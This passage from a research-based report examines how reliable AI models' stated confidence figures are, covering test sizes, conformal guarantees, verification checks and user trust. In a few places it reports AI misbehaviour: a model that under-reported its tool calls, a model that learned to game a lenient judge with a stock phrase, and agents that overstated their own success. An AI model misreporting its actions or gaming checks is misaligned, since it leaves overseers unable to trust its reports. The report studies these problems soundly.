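where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. With $\alpha = -0.75$, Llama-3.1-8B stated 18% confidence on average on mathematics problems. With no push it stated 45%, and with $\alpha = 0.75$ it stated 86%. The problems were equally hard in each case.

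To make the stated figure accurate, the researchers used the accuracy direction to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then chose the value of $\alpha$ that should produce a matching figure. On mathematics, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

These results look better than what a user would see. Each steered figure is the average of 50 ratings, which Miao and Ungar compared with the share of 50 separate attempts that were right. A single rating would vary more. The figure also applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. The estimate from the accuracy direction is already a usable confidence figure, so a developer could show users that estimate without changing the model's own figure.

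The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis. These small models contained much of the information needed for an accurate figure, but the figures they wrote didn't reflect it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to train models to write better figures. It is still unknown whether the much larger models behind commercial assistants have the same gap. Opus 4.6's good scores suggest that its figures, at least, draw on something related to accuracy.

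### How often high figures are wrong

For some models, the published results show how often answers with a high figure were wrong, or at least set limits on it:

| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong answers if the figures were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, three public sets | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, three public sets | 95% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, true-or-false trivia | 90% or more | 9% to 16% | under 1% |
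| Gemini 2.5 Pro, science trivia | 90% or more | at most 4.4% | under 5% |

The first two rows come from Dai and Wang. The other two follow from the averages that Michael and colleagues published. If a model's average stated confidence is $\bar{p}$, the share $f$ of its answers with a figure below 90% can be no larger than $(1-\bar{p})/0.1$, because each of those answers falls short of 100% by more than ten points. With $e$ for the share of all answers that are wrong, and $f$ at its largest possible value, the error rate among the high figures must lie in the range

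$$\frac{e-f}{1-f} \;\le\; \text{error rate} \;\le\; \frac{e}{1-f},$$

or between zero and the upper limit if the lower one is negative. On the true-or-false trivia, $\bar{p}$ was 0.9935 and $e$ was 0.151, so at most 6.5% of the answers had a figure below 90%. Even if every one of those was wrong, at least 9% of the answers with high figures were wrong too.

On some questions, GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models were therefore wrong at least three times as often as their high figures implied. On science trivia, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers with high figures were right about as often as the figures implied, and perhaps more often. A user who sees only "95%" can't tell which case applies, and neither can a developer who knows only the model's average calibration.

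The results suggest that some high figures are informative, but that developers should test them before showing them to users. Opus 4.6 is the most promising case because its average stated confidence was below its accuracy on every kind of question in ConfidenceBench. However, a model can be underconfident on average and still be wrong more than one time in twenty when it states 95% confidence. Overconfidence is worst on difficult questions (the hard-easy effect), so a developer who tests high figures on easy questions is likely to approve figures that overstate accuracy on harder ones.

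## How much testing a high figure needs

To justify showing "99%", a developer needs to check several hundred answers to which the system assigned this figure and find almost no errors. For "99.9%", the developer needs several thousand. The test measures only the average accuracy of such answers, for the model and the kind of questions tested.

### Counting the test answers

Suppose a developer marks $n$ answers labelled 99% and all of them are right. A less accurate system could have managed this by luck. If each answer has a chance $a$ of being right, the chance that all $n$ are right is $a^n$. Once $a^n$ falls to 0.05, a system with accuracy $a$ or lower would produce a perfect record at most one time in twenty. The developer can then claim accuracy of at least $a$ at the 95% confidence level, a common standard in statistics that has nothing to do with the figure on the label. The number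 of answers needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln a} \approx \frac{3}{1-a}.$$

This comes to 59 answers for 95%, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. If the developer allows up to $k$ errors, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}(1-a)^j a^{\,n-j} \le 0.05.$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use this bound for image classifiers and describe it as the tightest possible in their setting. Each permitted error adds a good deal to the count:

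| Accuracy to support | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The developer has to choose a column before marking any answers. Someone who plans for 299 answers with no errors, finds an error and then extends the test to 473 answers has given the system two chances to pass, which raises the risk of approving a bad figure above 5%.

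Only answers with the label count towards these totals. If a model writes 99% on one answer in ten, collecting 299 such answers takes about 3,000 test questions. The calculation also assumes that the test questions are drawn independently from those users will ask. Testing ten rewordings of one question may add little information beyond testing the question once.

A system that is right exactly 99% of the time gets 299 answers in a row right only about 5% of the time, so a test that requires a perfect record on 299 answers would nearly always reject an accurate 99% label. To pass nine times in ten, the system would need an accuracy of about 99.96%. A developer who wants accurate labels to pass has to accept a margin below the stated figure. For example, 1,000 answers with at most 12 errors support an accuracy of at least 98%, and a system that is right 99% of the time passes that test about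 four times in five.

The same calculation shows a weakness in the display rule set out earlier. In the sample record for that rule, 566 of the 600 answers labelled 95% were right, which is within the two-point margin. But the record only supports an accuracy of at least about 92.5%, so the true figure could fall outside the margin. A stricter rule would require this lower limit to be within two points of the stated figure.

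### A weak group inside a good average

Suppose 80% of the questions are easy and the system gets 99% of them right, while it gets 79% of the hard ones right. The average is

$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.79 = 0.95.$$

If the system labels every answer 95%, it is perfectly calibrated, since 95% of its answers are correct overall. But the label misleads users who ask hard questions, because the answers they get are wrong 21% of the time, about four times as often as the label implies. A larger test doesn't fix this, because it only makes the developer more certain of the overall accuracy.

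In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. If a group makes up a share $g$ of all cases and the overall error rate is $e$, the group's error rate could be as high as $e/g$. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients therefore takes 99.5% accuracy overall, so a system that is right 95% of the time can't offer that guarantee this way. For methods that predict a range of values, they proved that nothing does essentially better than this crude approach of raising the overall requirement, unless it makes assumptions about the data.

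A developer can offer guarantees for groups it names in advance. Testing ten groups at the 99% level takes at least 2,990 labelled answers, and running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one group passes by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer can allow each group a 0.5% risk, which raises the requirement to 528 answers per group, all correct, or 5,280 in total.

Researchers have begun to apply this to language models. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports better reliability within subgroups when the cutoff for accepting an answer varies with features of the question. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes earlier work by Cherian and colleagues that extends such guarantees across subgroups of prompts. Both methods require someone to think of the weak group beforehand. Grouping questions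 by difficulty is the obvious choice, but a developer usually has to guess difficulty from the topic, the language or how obscure the subject is.

### Guarantees about many answers

Selective answering means giving an answer only when a score of the system's certainty passes a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv use test data to choose the threshold. They try several, calculate the highest error rate consistent with the results at each, and look for one that keeps this rate below a target while accepting as many cases as possible. Each threshold tried is another chance to pass by luck, so they divide the permitted chance of a lucky pass among them. With 5,000 test cases, their method tries 13 thresholds, which would raise the number of answers needed to support a 99% figure, all of them correct, from 299 to 554. On a standard set of small images, they could guarantee an error rate of at most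 1% while accepting 78% of the images.

Language models have done less well. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their score measures how much the meaning varies among ten answers to the same question. Their strictest target was a 5% error rate, so their results don't support a 99% label. At that target, the method kept 24% to 72% of answers to trivia questions, depending on the model. For one model, it found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 random divisions of the data.

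When a system rarely passes a test, its passes are less trustworthy. With Vicuna-13B on common-sense questions, the method found no threshold in 86 of 100 divisions, and in the other 14 the average error rate was 5.5%, above the target. This is consistent with the theory, which limits how often the method approves a bad threshold across all attempts, including those where it approves none. But in practice Dong and Shinnou gave every threshold the full risk allowance, although their proof divides it among them.

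Even a published method for choosing a confidence threshold can exceed its error limit. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a constructed case in which an existing method, set to allow 20% errors, has a true error rate of 20.8%. This small excess comes from picking the most permissive threshold that happens to look acceptable in the test data. The paper's safer method can be very cautious, keeping 0.4% of one model's trivia answers and 5.8% of another's at the same 20% target.

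Their results also include a weak group of the kind described above. On common-sense questions, the safer method started from a cautious threshold for Qwen2.5-32B and then accepted about ten more answers per hundred questions. Of these added answers, 23% were wrong, which was above the target, although the error rate among all accepted answers was under 8%.

Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, can handle long answers that are partly right. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split GPT-4's answers into separate claims, scored the model's certainty about each and deleted those below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, they found the lowest safe one for each of $n$ test questions, meaning that every claim left at that cutoff or any higher one was right. They then sorted these values and used the one in position

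$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. If a new question comes from the same source, its own safe cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. The shortened answer is therefore entirely right with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

For 99%, this needs only 99 test questions instead of the 299 above, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the test sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 questions, the rule uses the strictest of the 99 cutoffs, and the chance that its true success rate is below 99% can be as high as $0.99^{99}$, or 37%. With 299 questions, the strictest cutoff lowers that maximum to $0.99^{299}$, or 5%.

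Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of entirely correct answers from 30% to 80% on one test of factual writing and from 75% to 95% on mathematics, while keeping most of the claims. Their definition counts an empty answer as correct, so anyone judging such a guarantee also needs to know how much of each answer is kept.

### Why no test gives the chance for one question

A user may read "95%" as the chance that this particular answer is right, but none of these methods provides that. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a limit on what test data can show about a single case.

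One system has a 95% chance of being right on every question. Another is always right on 95% of questions and always wrong on the rest. If no question appears twice, their test results look alike, however many answers the developer marks. A range for the chance of being right on a given question must therefore often reach 0% or 100% to be reliably correct for both systems.

Barber's bound shows how wide it has to be. Let $t$ be the chance of an error, the same on every question, and $\alpha$ the share of new questions on which the range may miss the true chance. When $t$ is no larger than $\alpha$ and $\alpha$ is below one half, the average width is at least

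$$\frac{t}{2\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the range must be at least 50 percentage points wide for a system that is right 95% of the time, and at least 10 points wide for one that is right 99% of the time. The theorem applies when the chance of an exact repeat is zero, which is only approximately true of what people type into an assistant. A developer could get a narrower range by assuming that similar questions have similar chances, but would have to defend that assumption. Evidence about the particular answer, such as a source that confirms it, can also narrow the range.

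Calibration is easier to achieve because it concerns all the answers with the same figure. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that it can be guaranteed without assumptions only if the system sorts cases into a countable set of separate groups, such as answers labelled 90%, 95% and 99%. This rules out methods that can output any value on a continuous scale. The result favours a product that shows a few fixed figures, each tested separately. Because the models tend to write the same round numbers, the developer at least has fewer figures to test.

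### When a test lapses

Dong and Shinnou spell out the conditions for their guarantee: the test questions and the users' questions come from the same distribution, and the model and its way of generating text stay fixed. Several ordinary events break them:

- The developer releases a new model version.
- Someone changes the prompt or the way the software asks for confidence. As Kim and Kang's experiments showed, the text before an answer can change the results considerably.
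- Users start asking different questions. In the example above, if hard questions rise from 20% to 50% of the total, accuracy falls from 95% to 89% although the model is the same.
- Test questions leak into the training data. If half of them leaked and the model gets all of those right, but only 90% of the others, it scores 95% on the test and 90% for users.
- The facts change, as they did when Equatorial Guinea moved its capital.

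If the mix of easy and hard questions changes, a developer with separate results for each can work out the 89% without a new test. Gupta and colleagues extend their guarantees to such changes. If users bring a kind of question that the test didn't include, the developer has to mark new answers. Leaked questions are worse than a small sample, because adding more of them makes a wrong result look more precise.

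Repeated testing can also make results less reliable, even if the questions never leaked. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each of which produces correct answers 93% of the time, and tests each on 59 fresh questions. Each prompt has only a 1.4% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score is 24%. The developer should test the winning prompt again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

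### Monitoring after release

Once the assistant is in use, hardly anyone marks its answers. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a user who trusted a wrong answer labelled 99% may never find out it was wrong. The developer can instead pay experts to mark a random sample of the answers shown with that label.

Suppose the experts mark 100 such answers a month, and the developer withdraws the label if four or more are wrong:

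| True accuracy of answers labelled 99% | Chance of withdrawal each month |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 99% |

This plan detects a collapse in accuracy quickly and rarely withdraws an accurate label, but it is slow to detect a smaller decline. If accuracy slips to 98%, which doubles the errors, the developer would take about seven months on average to react. Adding up the results over several months would help. So would marking more answers from groups that did badly in the original test, provided the developer then weights each group by how common it is.

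A developer can spot some warning signs without marking any answers. If the share of answers labelled 99% jumps from 10% to 30%, or many more questions arrive in another language, the developer has good reason to repeat the test. Running a fixed set of private questions every week can reveal an unannounced change in the model. Steady numbers don't prove that the label is still accurate, though, because a model can keep writing 99% as often while users ask harder questions.

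Random samples may be hard to get when conversations are private. If the sample includes only users who agree to share their questions, the result may not hold for the others, who might be asking about their health or legal problems.

Other fields already expect this kind of work. US guidance for banks calls for comparing a model's results with actual outcomes and for ongoing monitoring, and principles for medical devices that use machine learning call for independent test sets and monitoring during use, according to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026).

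### Answers with no single right version

Critics could object that this testing works for questions about capitals and arithmetic but not for the summaries, explanations and advice that people often want. Much of the research does not address this problem. For example, *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, uses short factual questions with one verifiable answer and leaves longer responses to future work.

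Mohri and Hashimoto's approach partly addresses this. They count an answer as right if a reference text, such as the relevant Wikipedia pages, implies everything in it. The marker can be an expert, a paid member of the public or a fact-checking program. The guarantee then holds only relative to that marker's judgments. If the marker notices only half of the errors, 299 answers all marked right support an accuracy of 98%, and 598 are needed to support 99%.

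Programs that mark answers also need a cutoff. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a claim counts as correct if its support from the reference reaches a level fixed for the task. Dong and Shinnou accept a trivia answer if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.6. By that standard, Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5% of the trivia questions wrong. When Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the same model on questions from the same collection, the older method could keep only about 35% of the model's answers at a 20% error rate, so the model's overall error rate must have been above 20%. The prompts may also have differed, but lenient marking could easily account for much of the gap, and such marking would make a 95% label look better supported than it is.

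A confidence figure for a long answer could refer to each claim or to the whole. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 82%. For the whole answer to reach 99%, each claim would need about 99.95%. A display rule should therefore require the label to show which one the figure refers to.

For advice, there may be no reference text to check against. A developer could instead ask two doctors to review each answer and show the user how often both accepted answers of that kind. This figure can be tested, but it measures the doctors' approval rather than the truth. If the doctors disagree about one answer in ten, the figure can't exceed 90%. Where nobody can say what would make an answer wrong, "99%" has no clear meaning, and the assistant would do better to explain its reasons for doubt in words.

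## What a check on a single answer adds

Testing many answers shows how often answers in that group are right. Checking a single answer, for instance by looking up a source or running its code, can justify a higher confidence figure for that answer, provided the check catches nearly all wrong answers.

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a check passes 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 76 right and 4 wrong answers pass, so an answer that passes has a 95% chance of being right. The 20 answers that fail include 4 right ones, so an answer that fails has a 20% chance of being right. A developer could use a check like this to get the 95% and 20% labels in the earlier example of good discrimination.

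In general, let $q$ be the system's accuracy before the check, $s$ the share of right answers that pass and $w$ the share of wrong answers that pass. The chance of being right after a pass is

$$q' = \frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)w}.$$

With $s$ at 95%, the result depends heavily on $w$ and on where the system starts:

| Wrong answers that pass | After a pass, starting from 80% | After a pass, starting from 50% |
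|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 61% |
| 20% | 95% | 83% |
| 10% | 97% | 90% |
| 3.8% | 99% | 96% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 99% |

A check can raise the justified confidence in a system's answer from 80% to 99% only if it passes no more than about 3.8% of wrong answers. By the standard used for test counts above, a developer could support that claim by testing the check on 77 wrong answers and finding that it rejects them all. If a model reviews its own work and passes 60% of its errors, the justified confidence rises only to 86%.

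The calculation has to start from measured accuracy. If a model's stated confidence were 95% but it was right 80% of the time, starting from the stated figure would give 98.9% after a pass, when the true figure would be 95%.

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates but is fully independent, about 72 of the 76 right answers and 0.8 of the 4 wrong ones pass again, and the figure rises from 95% to 98.9%. If it repeats the first check's mistakes, the same 80 answers pass and the figure stays at 95%.

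Retrying can also cancel most of the benefit. Suppose the system gets the same 80% of questions right on every attempt and the rest wrong, and it keeps answering each question until an answer passes, up to ten times. If the check judges each attempt independently, a wrong answer eventually passes on 89% of the questions the system gets wrong, and only 82% of the answers that pass are right. The 95% figure holds for answers that pass on the first attempt.

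### What each kind of check can catch

| Check | What it can catch | What a pass leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | Guesses that vary between attempts | Errors the model makes every time |
| Self-review | Slips that show up on a second reading | Errors the model also makes as a reviewer |
| A second model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors that both models make |
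| Retrieving a source | Answers that contradict the source | Whether the source is right and current |
| Running code | Crashes and wrong results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the program does what the user wanted |
| Formal proof | Invalid steps | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Human review | Errors the reviewer has the knowledge and time to find | Everything else |

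Asking the same question again is easy because it needs no other system. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls wrong answers "self-consistent errors" when they keep the same meaning across 15 further attempts, and a check for agreement passes all of them. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that agreement stops working as a measure of uncertainty in these same cases.

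Cacioli had the small Gemma model attempt each training question ten times, and it was wrong every time on 36.5% of the questions. Those questions accounted for at least 72% of all its wrong answers. An agreement check would still flag some of these, because the model may have given different wrong answers each time. Cacioli's near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for ten attempts comes from counting how many were right, which requires an answer key. A product can only count how many attempts agree, so the figure doesn't show how well a product could do.

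Self-review has a similar weakness, because whatever caused the mistake may still be there when the model checks its answer. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was overall.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. They define "verifier gain" as the rise in accuracy after an answer passes the check, such as the 15 points from 80% to 95%. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Part of the reason may be that newer models already check themselves while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models but in only 1% to 2% of those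 from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The measured accuracy of a model like Qwen3 already includes the benefit of those checks, so another self-review would add less.

A model isn't always worst at judging its own work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as checkers of difficult mathematics. GPT-5 and Gemini each caught the smallest share of errors when checking Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost everything correct, so its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

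### Checks by a second model

A second model is better than self-review on average, but it can still pass many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the programs and models that score answers during training. In one study, a language model checking school-competition mathematics passed 33.6% of wrong answers and 83.8% of right ones. If 80% of a system's answers are right, a pass from that checker supports a stated confidence of 91%.

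Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right about 92% of the time, but any two made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This implies that when one was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60% of the time. Agreement between two of them therefore raises the chance that the answer is right from 92% to about 95%, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

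By the same rough arithmetic, agreement from one of the small open models in that study would be worth nearly as much. Those models were right only about two thirds of the time, but their errors had little in common with those of the larger models.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because they can all make the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which those people disagreed.

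A check can also become less useful when the system it checks improves. According to Gupta and Joshi, one checker that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If a system is right 95% of the time and the check passes 83% of its errors, a pass raises the chance that an answer is right only to about 96%. The developer therefore has to measure the check's performance again for each new model.

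It is also risky to train a model on the check that is supposed to justify its figures. In another study from the survey, a model trained against a lenient judge wrote "Thought Process:" as 94% of its outputs because the judge accepted that phrase. A developer who trains on one check should keep a different one for deciding whether to show users a high figure.

### Sources, code, proofs and people

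Checking an answer against a source can catch an invented answer but may miss an old error or an outdated fact. An outdated source, for example, could still confirm "Malabo" as the capital of Equatorial Guinea. Few developers seem to have measured how many wrong answers pass such checks, so a developer who relies on the checks will probably have to measure this themselves.

Running code gives firmer evidence, but only for the inputs tested. The survey describes a widely used set of programming exercises whose original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. In another study, a program that searched for weaknesses in the tests found a known-incorrect fix that passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Ordinary mistakes would presumably pass less often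 than fixes found by a deliberate search.

A program such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, but it can't establish that the statement it proved means the same as the user's question. An audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 findings, among them statements that were true for trivial reasons. One system translated answers into formal statements automatically before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, far too few for a "proved" label to justify 99% confidence.

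Human reviewers may make different mistakes from a model. By Kohli's measure, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, and human annotators to between 4.0 and 5.8. These figures show how independent the annotators were of one another, but they don't measure how many of a model's errors a reviewer would miss.

*AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, advises developers to show reviewers the agent's confidence when they have to judge whether a recommendation is correct. That may help reviewers decide where to look hardest. But if their approval will be used to justify the figure, it would be better to hide the figure until they have reached a verdict, since a reviewer who defers to "95%" adds no new evidence. AWS considers the agent's confidence less useful when reviewers decide whether to allow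 a risky action, because the agent wouldn't normally have proposed an action it had judged to be wrong. For those decisions, AWS recommends independent signals instead.

### Search and code affect confidence differently

Giving a model a tool may change its stated confidence even when the answer is still wrong. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with no tool, with a tool it had only been told how to use, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. They then compared its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings:

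| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool with instructions | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 mathematics | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because failed code usually produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The model may then treat having searched as a reason for confidence.

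This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject. The model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, and the researchers trained it differently for each. The benefit of code was also modest, since the model still stated at least 86% confidence on average when it was wrong. Search raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1% on Natural Questions, so removing it would be a poor remedy.

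Xuan and colleagues tried to correct the figures through training instead. The RLCR reward described earlier cut the search model's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to RLCR giving right and wrong answers the same reward when the stated confidence is 0%. A reward that was always higher for right answers kept accuracy at 45.5% but left the ECE at 0.303.

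An exploratory experiment suggests that another system's claim can have a similar effect. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 a set of 53 factual questions, some with a plausible wrong answer presented as another AI agent's. When the model could search but couldn't open pages or run code, seeing the wrong answer beforehand raised its average confidence from 45.5% to 69.2%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 32.5% to 34.0%.

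The model adopted the wrong claim 54.2% of the time in that setting and 4.2% of the time when it could also open pages and run code. When it had to commit to its own answer before seeing the claim, it switched to or kept the wrong value in 31.6% of trials. Labeling the claim as unverified made little difference, with adoption at 49.5%. Correct claims raised the model's confidence to 77.2%, only eight points higher than wrong ones did, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether the claim was correct.

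Liu registered the experiment in advance, but the model exceeded its limit on tool calls so often that, under the registered rules, all the results count as exploratory. The confidence comparison was exploratory from the start. Liu tested only one model and chose questions that it couldn't answer from memory and whose answers didn't appear on the first page of search results. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary questions. According to the tool records, the model under-reported its calls in 30.4% of trials, which is a good reason to take evidence of a check from the software's log.

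### Agents that predict their own success

Agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, are a demanding case for self-review. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished piece of work and estimated the chance that it was correct:

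| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewers rated 72% of the failed work at 70% or higher. Even if they had rated every success that high too, only about 35% of the work with such ratings would have been correct.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share of failures with these ratings to 45%. In one case, a reviewer with the ordinary instructions gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. For GPT, though, bug-hunting lowered the estimates by about as much for successes as for failures, so recalibration could have had the same effect. For the other two models, it seemed to distinguish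 successes from failures somewhat better, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, but the difference was again within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. Asking partway through didn't help much either, because Claude's confidence fell as the work progressed in 97% of cases, for successes as well as failures.

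Each task took at most about 15 minutes to run, so the results may not hold for work that lasts hours. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that every tested model overestimated its success on 1,140 shorter programming tasks before attempting them, although most were better than chance at distinguishing easier tasks from harder ones. An agent's forecast may therefore help a developer choose which work to inspect, but it's a poor basis for telling a user that the work is 95% likely to be correct.

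### Which answers deserve a check

Critics can object that checking every answer would be slow and expensive. Ten attempts at a question cost about ten times as much as one. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, the ordinary review cost $0.23 per task and the bug-hunting review cost $0.52. Across 300 tasks, the bug-hunting review would have cost an extra $87 and left about 58 fewer failures with a high rating, which is roughly $1.50 per failure. That is cheap for checking software a company is about to install, but too much for checking an answer about a film's release date.

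Checks also become less efficient as the system improves. When the system is right 80% of the time, the check from the start of this section catches about one error for every six answers checked. At 99% accuracy, it catches one for every 125 and rejects about six right answers for each error caught. Such a check makes sense for an answer about a drug dose but hardly ever for a trivia answer.

It would be better for a developer to start by checking answers where a high figure would change what the user does and a mistake would do serious harm. The developer shouldn't choose answers for their low stated confidence, because that leaves the high figures untested. The developer can first run a check that uses few resources, then send only the answers that pass to one that uses many. In the example, the first check removes a fifth of the answers.

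Most users don't have to wait for the check. The software can show the answer at once and add the confidence figure when the check finishes. If the check fails, it can put a warning beside the answer. The warning comes too late for someone who has already acted on the answer, so for a drug dose or a bank transfer the software should hold back the answer until the check is done.

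## What people do with the figure they see

An accurate confidence figure is useful only if it changes what people do, for example by leading them to check the answers most likely to be wrong. In experiments, people trust an answer more when the system presents it with high confidence, whether or not it is right. The benefit of showing the figures therefore depends on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Few of these experiments showed people figures of 90% or more, so they give only indirect evidence about figures that high.

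### Trust in a single answer

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was right for some participants and wrong for others. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

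The screenshot had one of six designs:

- no indicator
- a text label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources plus a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so the indicator was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

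The usual measure of such effects is the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how much ratings vary within a group:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The first two values below can be calculated from the published averages and standard deviations for the roughly 4,100 people who saw a confidence indicator.

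| Comparison | Effect size $d$ |
|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy, high or low confidence shown | 0.17 |
| Perceived accuracy, right or wrong answer | 0.17 |
| Trust before the reveal, text label or percentage | 0.13 |
| Trust before the reveal, source icons or percentage | 0.16 |
| Trust after the reveal, right or wrong answer | 1.94 |

The first two rows are the most worrying. A high-confidence indicator raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points on the five-point scale, about as much as a correct answer did. Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and a misleading indicator was enough to cancel the small difference they noticed.

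After the reveal, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. But ordinary users aren't told whether an answer was right before they act on it, so their situation is closer to the first half of the experiment.

Average trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and that developers should therefore prefer cautious indicators. But the larger fall may have cancelled the extra trust that high confidence created.

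In the paper's analysis of perceived accuracy, the effect of high confidence didn't differ significantly between topics. This doesn't support its suggestion that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions. Participants were more sceptical of medical answers overall. The effects were small, perhaps because participants didn't have to act on the answers.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

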